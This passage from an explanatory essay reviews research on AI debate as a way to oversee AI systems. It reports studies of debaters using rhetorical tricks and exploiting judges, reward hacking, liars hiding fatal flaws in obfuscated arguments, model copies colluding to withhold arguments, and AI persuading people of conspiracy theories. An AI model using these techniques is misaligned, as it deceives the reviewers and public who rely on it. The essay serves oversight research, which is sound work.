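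Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed that advantage by giving neither side a hidden text. Their 507 participants judged statements about little-known science and technology, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Questions | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
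|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

The gain in the 2026 study is larger but harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The group finished at 57.6%, a score that about 90 people could reach by guessing. The study is therefore better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes judges reliable.

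Grouping the judges and weighting their votes by confidence helped more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An error rate of 25% is too high to rely on when deciding whether to release an AI system that could be dangerous.

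Debaters can also win by using rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening points. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which a trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick may have a smaller effect. But training a system to win debates would reward it for finding the tricks that work best.

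Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different stories. Some of the gap may exist because the stories where the correct side spoke second were harder.

### When a critic helps

Training an AI system takes far more debates than people have time to judge, so developers would need weaker AI models to judge most of them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested such judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judges could see all the information the debaters had. One AI proposed a solution and another accepted or disputed it. Neither had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, which makes the comparison with a single adviser fairer.

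The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in these three pairings, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic said without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use an AI critic could test for both conditions beforehand.

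In this experiment, a single critique worked as well as a back-and-forth debate. It also takes fewer resources and is closer to the AI reviewing that journals are already trying.

Debate does not help every AI judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results from training models through debate are also mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way did less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

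### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, so the honest debater couldn't point it out. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a liar says the number is prime and splits this into two claims: that it has no factor below some number *X*, and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor. If she guesses, the liar can split that claim in two as well, and so on.

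Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this argument, because mathematicians know that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. To build one, a liar picks a claim that sounds reasonable and has about a 50% chance of being true, argues that it supports the false answer, and repeats the process. The chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but the liar doesn't know where it is either, so cross-examination won't reveal it.

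To the judge, this looks the same as a long, correct argument. In both cases one side says that every step is fine, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, the judge would have to check 950 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding it. That means reading nearly the whole argument, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

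### Rules that make hiding a flaw less useful

The mathematics in the 2018 proposal assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore find any flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater needs only modest computing power, even against an opponent with far more. But debaters have to write out the full argument in steps a person could judge.

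*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving the two sides different jobs. A "prover" divides its claim into parts, and an "estimator" assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to choose a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one part in ten is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't improve much on that estimate for any part, so it gains little by challenging one, and hiding the flaw no longer wins the debate.

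Some correct arguments also lose under these rules, which accept only "stable" arguments. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't change the conclusion much. If a conclusion fails whenever any one part fails, small doubts about each part add up to a large doubt about the whole, so the argument isn't stable. The definition was hard to get right. The July 2026 version of the paper reports that three of the authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

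A simpler version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows what stability means. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. A liar says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the liar is wrong about at least 17. An opponent who checks ten of the 66 at random has about a 96% chance of finding one of these. But if the liar says that 50 papers support the claim, he may be wrong about only one, and ten checks have a 20% chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

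The saving can be large when each part has to be divided again. With three levels of division, each like the 66-paper case, an opponent who follows a single random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false statement, so about 190 attempts give a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Checking everything would mean judging almost a million statements. Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better if they use only people's verdicts and no information about how people reach them.

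These rules work well for a claim that many separate studies support. They are less useful for a long proof, where one bad step can ruin the result (though a proof checker may help), or for the claim that no input lets an intruder into a program. An argument that a powerful AI system is safe may well be fragile in the same way.

The theory also assumes that people judge the final small questions correctly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this among the conditions for using debate to train AI research agents. Another condition is that the debaters use the best arguments they can find. If both are copies of one model, they might deliberately withhold the same argument. The institute's researchers have some ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method yet.

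### Persuasion by AI

When an AI system explains its own research to a reviewer, it acts as a single adviser, and AI advisers have become very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.9 for the AI systems.

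The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Duane Gish also relied on volume in his debates with biologists.

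Listeners were bad at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner, AI or human, had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The effect on opinions faded, but five to ten months later the AI systems' effect was still 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, raising the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 for the fundraisers.

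People had no opponent to warn them in these conversations. A debate provides one, and a word limit like the one Carro and colleagues used stops either side from winning by writing more. A reviewer who asks an AI system to explain its work usually has no opponent to warn them and no limit on the explanation's length.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The same skill can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the change lasted at least two months. Many researchers had thought such beliefs hardly respond to evidence.

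Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against, although fact-checking found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

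For these participants, being persuaded was therefore very weak evidence of who was right. Scott Alexander had noticed the same thing when reading Velikovsky. The participants all started out undecided, so the results may not apply to committed believers such as Hampden.

The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to change a person's belief by 40 points or more (16% of participants, compared with 7%). When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. And when the researchers told the AI system to use only accurate statements, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. It raised belief partly by choosing true statements that gave a false impression, which a fact-checker checking one statement at a time could miss.

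Safeguards varied widely between companies' models. When asked to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it and lowered belief in it by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points. Requiring an AI system to tell the truth removes much of the danger that it will persuade people of falsehoods, but the developer has to enforce that rule, and the listener can't tell from the conversation whether the developer has done so.

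### Opponents who agree on a test

Human opponents can make a dispute easier to judge by agreeing on a test before they see the result. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. Kahneman did much to popularize it, and his paper with Klein on expert intuition is one example.

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set than towards assigned ones. Erez had found that they did, while Latham had found no difference. They designed new experiments together, with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator. In 1988 they reported that their results had differed mainly because of their instructions. Latham had explained why an assigned goal was reasonable, while Erez had only told people what it was. With an explanation, assigned goals worked about as well as goals people helped to set. Either psychologist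 could have repeated their own experiments many times without discovering this.

If both sides can find a test they think is fair and agree on it in advance, the result is harder to explain away, but they may still reject it. Hampden rejected the result of the test he had agreed to with Wallace. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and had independent laboratories test them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

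### Repeating a result before relying on it

An independent replication helps a judge who can't find the flaw in a study, because a chance result probably won't happen twice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new hypotheses are true, and a study detects 80% of true ones and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. The first round of studies supports 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so 64% of the supported hypotheses are true. If other teams repeat those studies with new data, about 64 true and 2 false hypotheses pass again, and the share rises to 97%. This requires a second study for every positive result, and about 16 true findings fail the second time by chance.

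After candidate-gene research failed, geneticists came to expect this kind of confirmation. Genome-wide studies use a much stricter threshold for significance, and researchers usually check the results in a second group of people.

Replication doesn't remove an error that both studies share. If the 45 false results came from a misleading measure, such as the count of extra heartbeats, and the second teams also used it, all 45 could pass again along with 64 true ones. Then 59% of the confirmed findings would be true. Using different methods helps more with shared errors than collecting more data. In AI research, using agents built on a different company's model would also help more than collecting more data.

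AI agents can repeat many alignment experiments cheaply, so requiring a replication before anyone relies on a result would often be practical. But an argument about how a much more powerful system would behave may not be based on any experiment that can be repeated.
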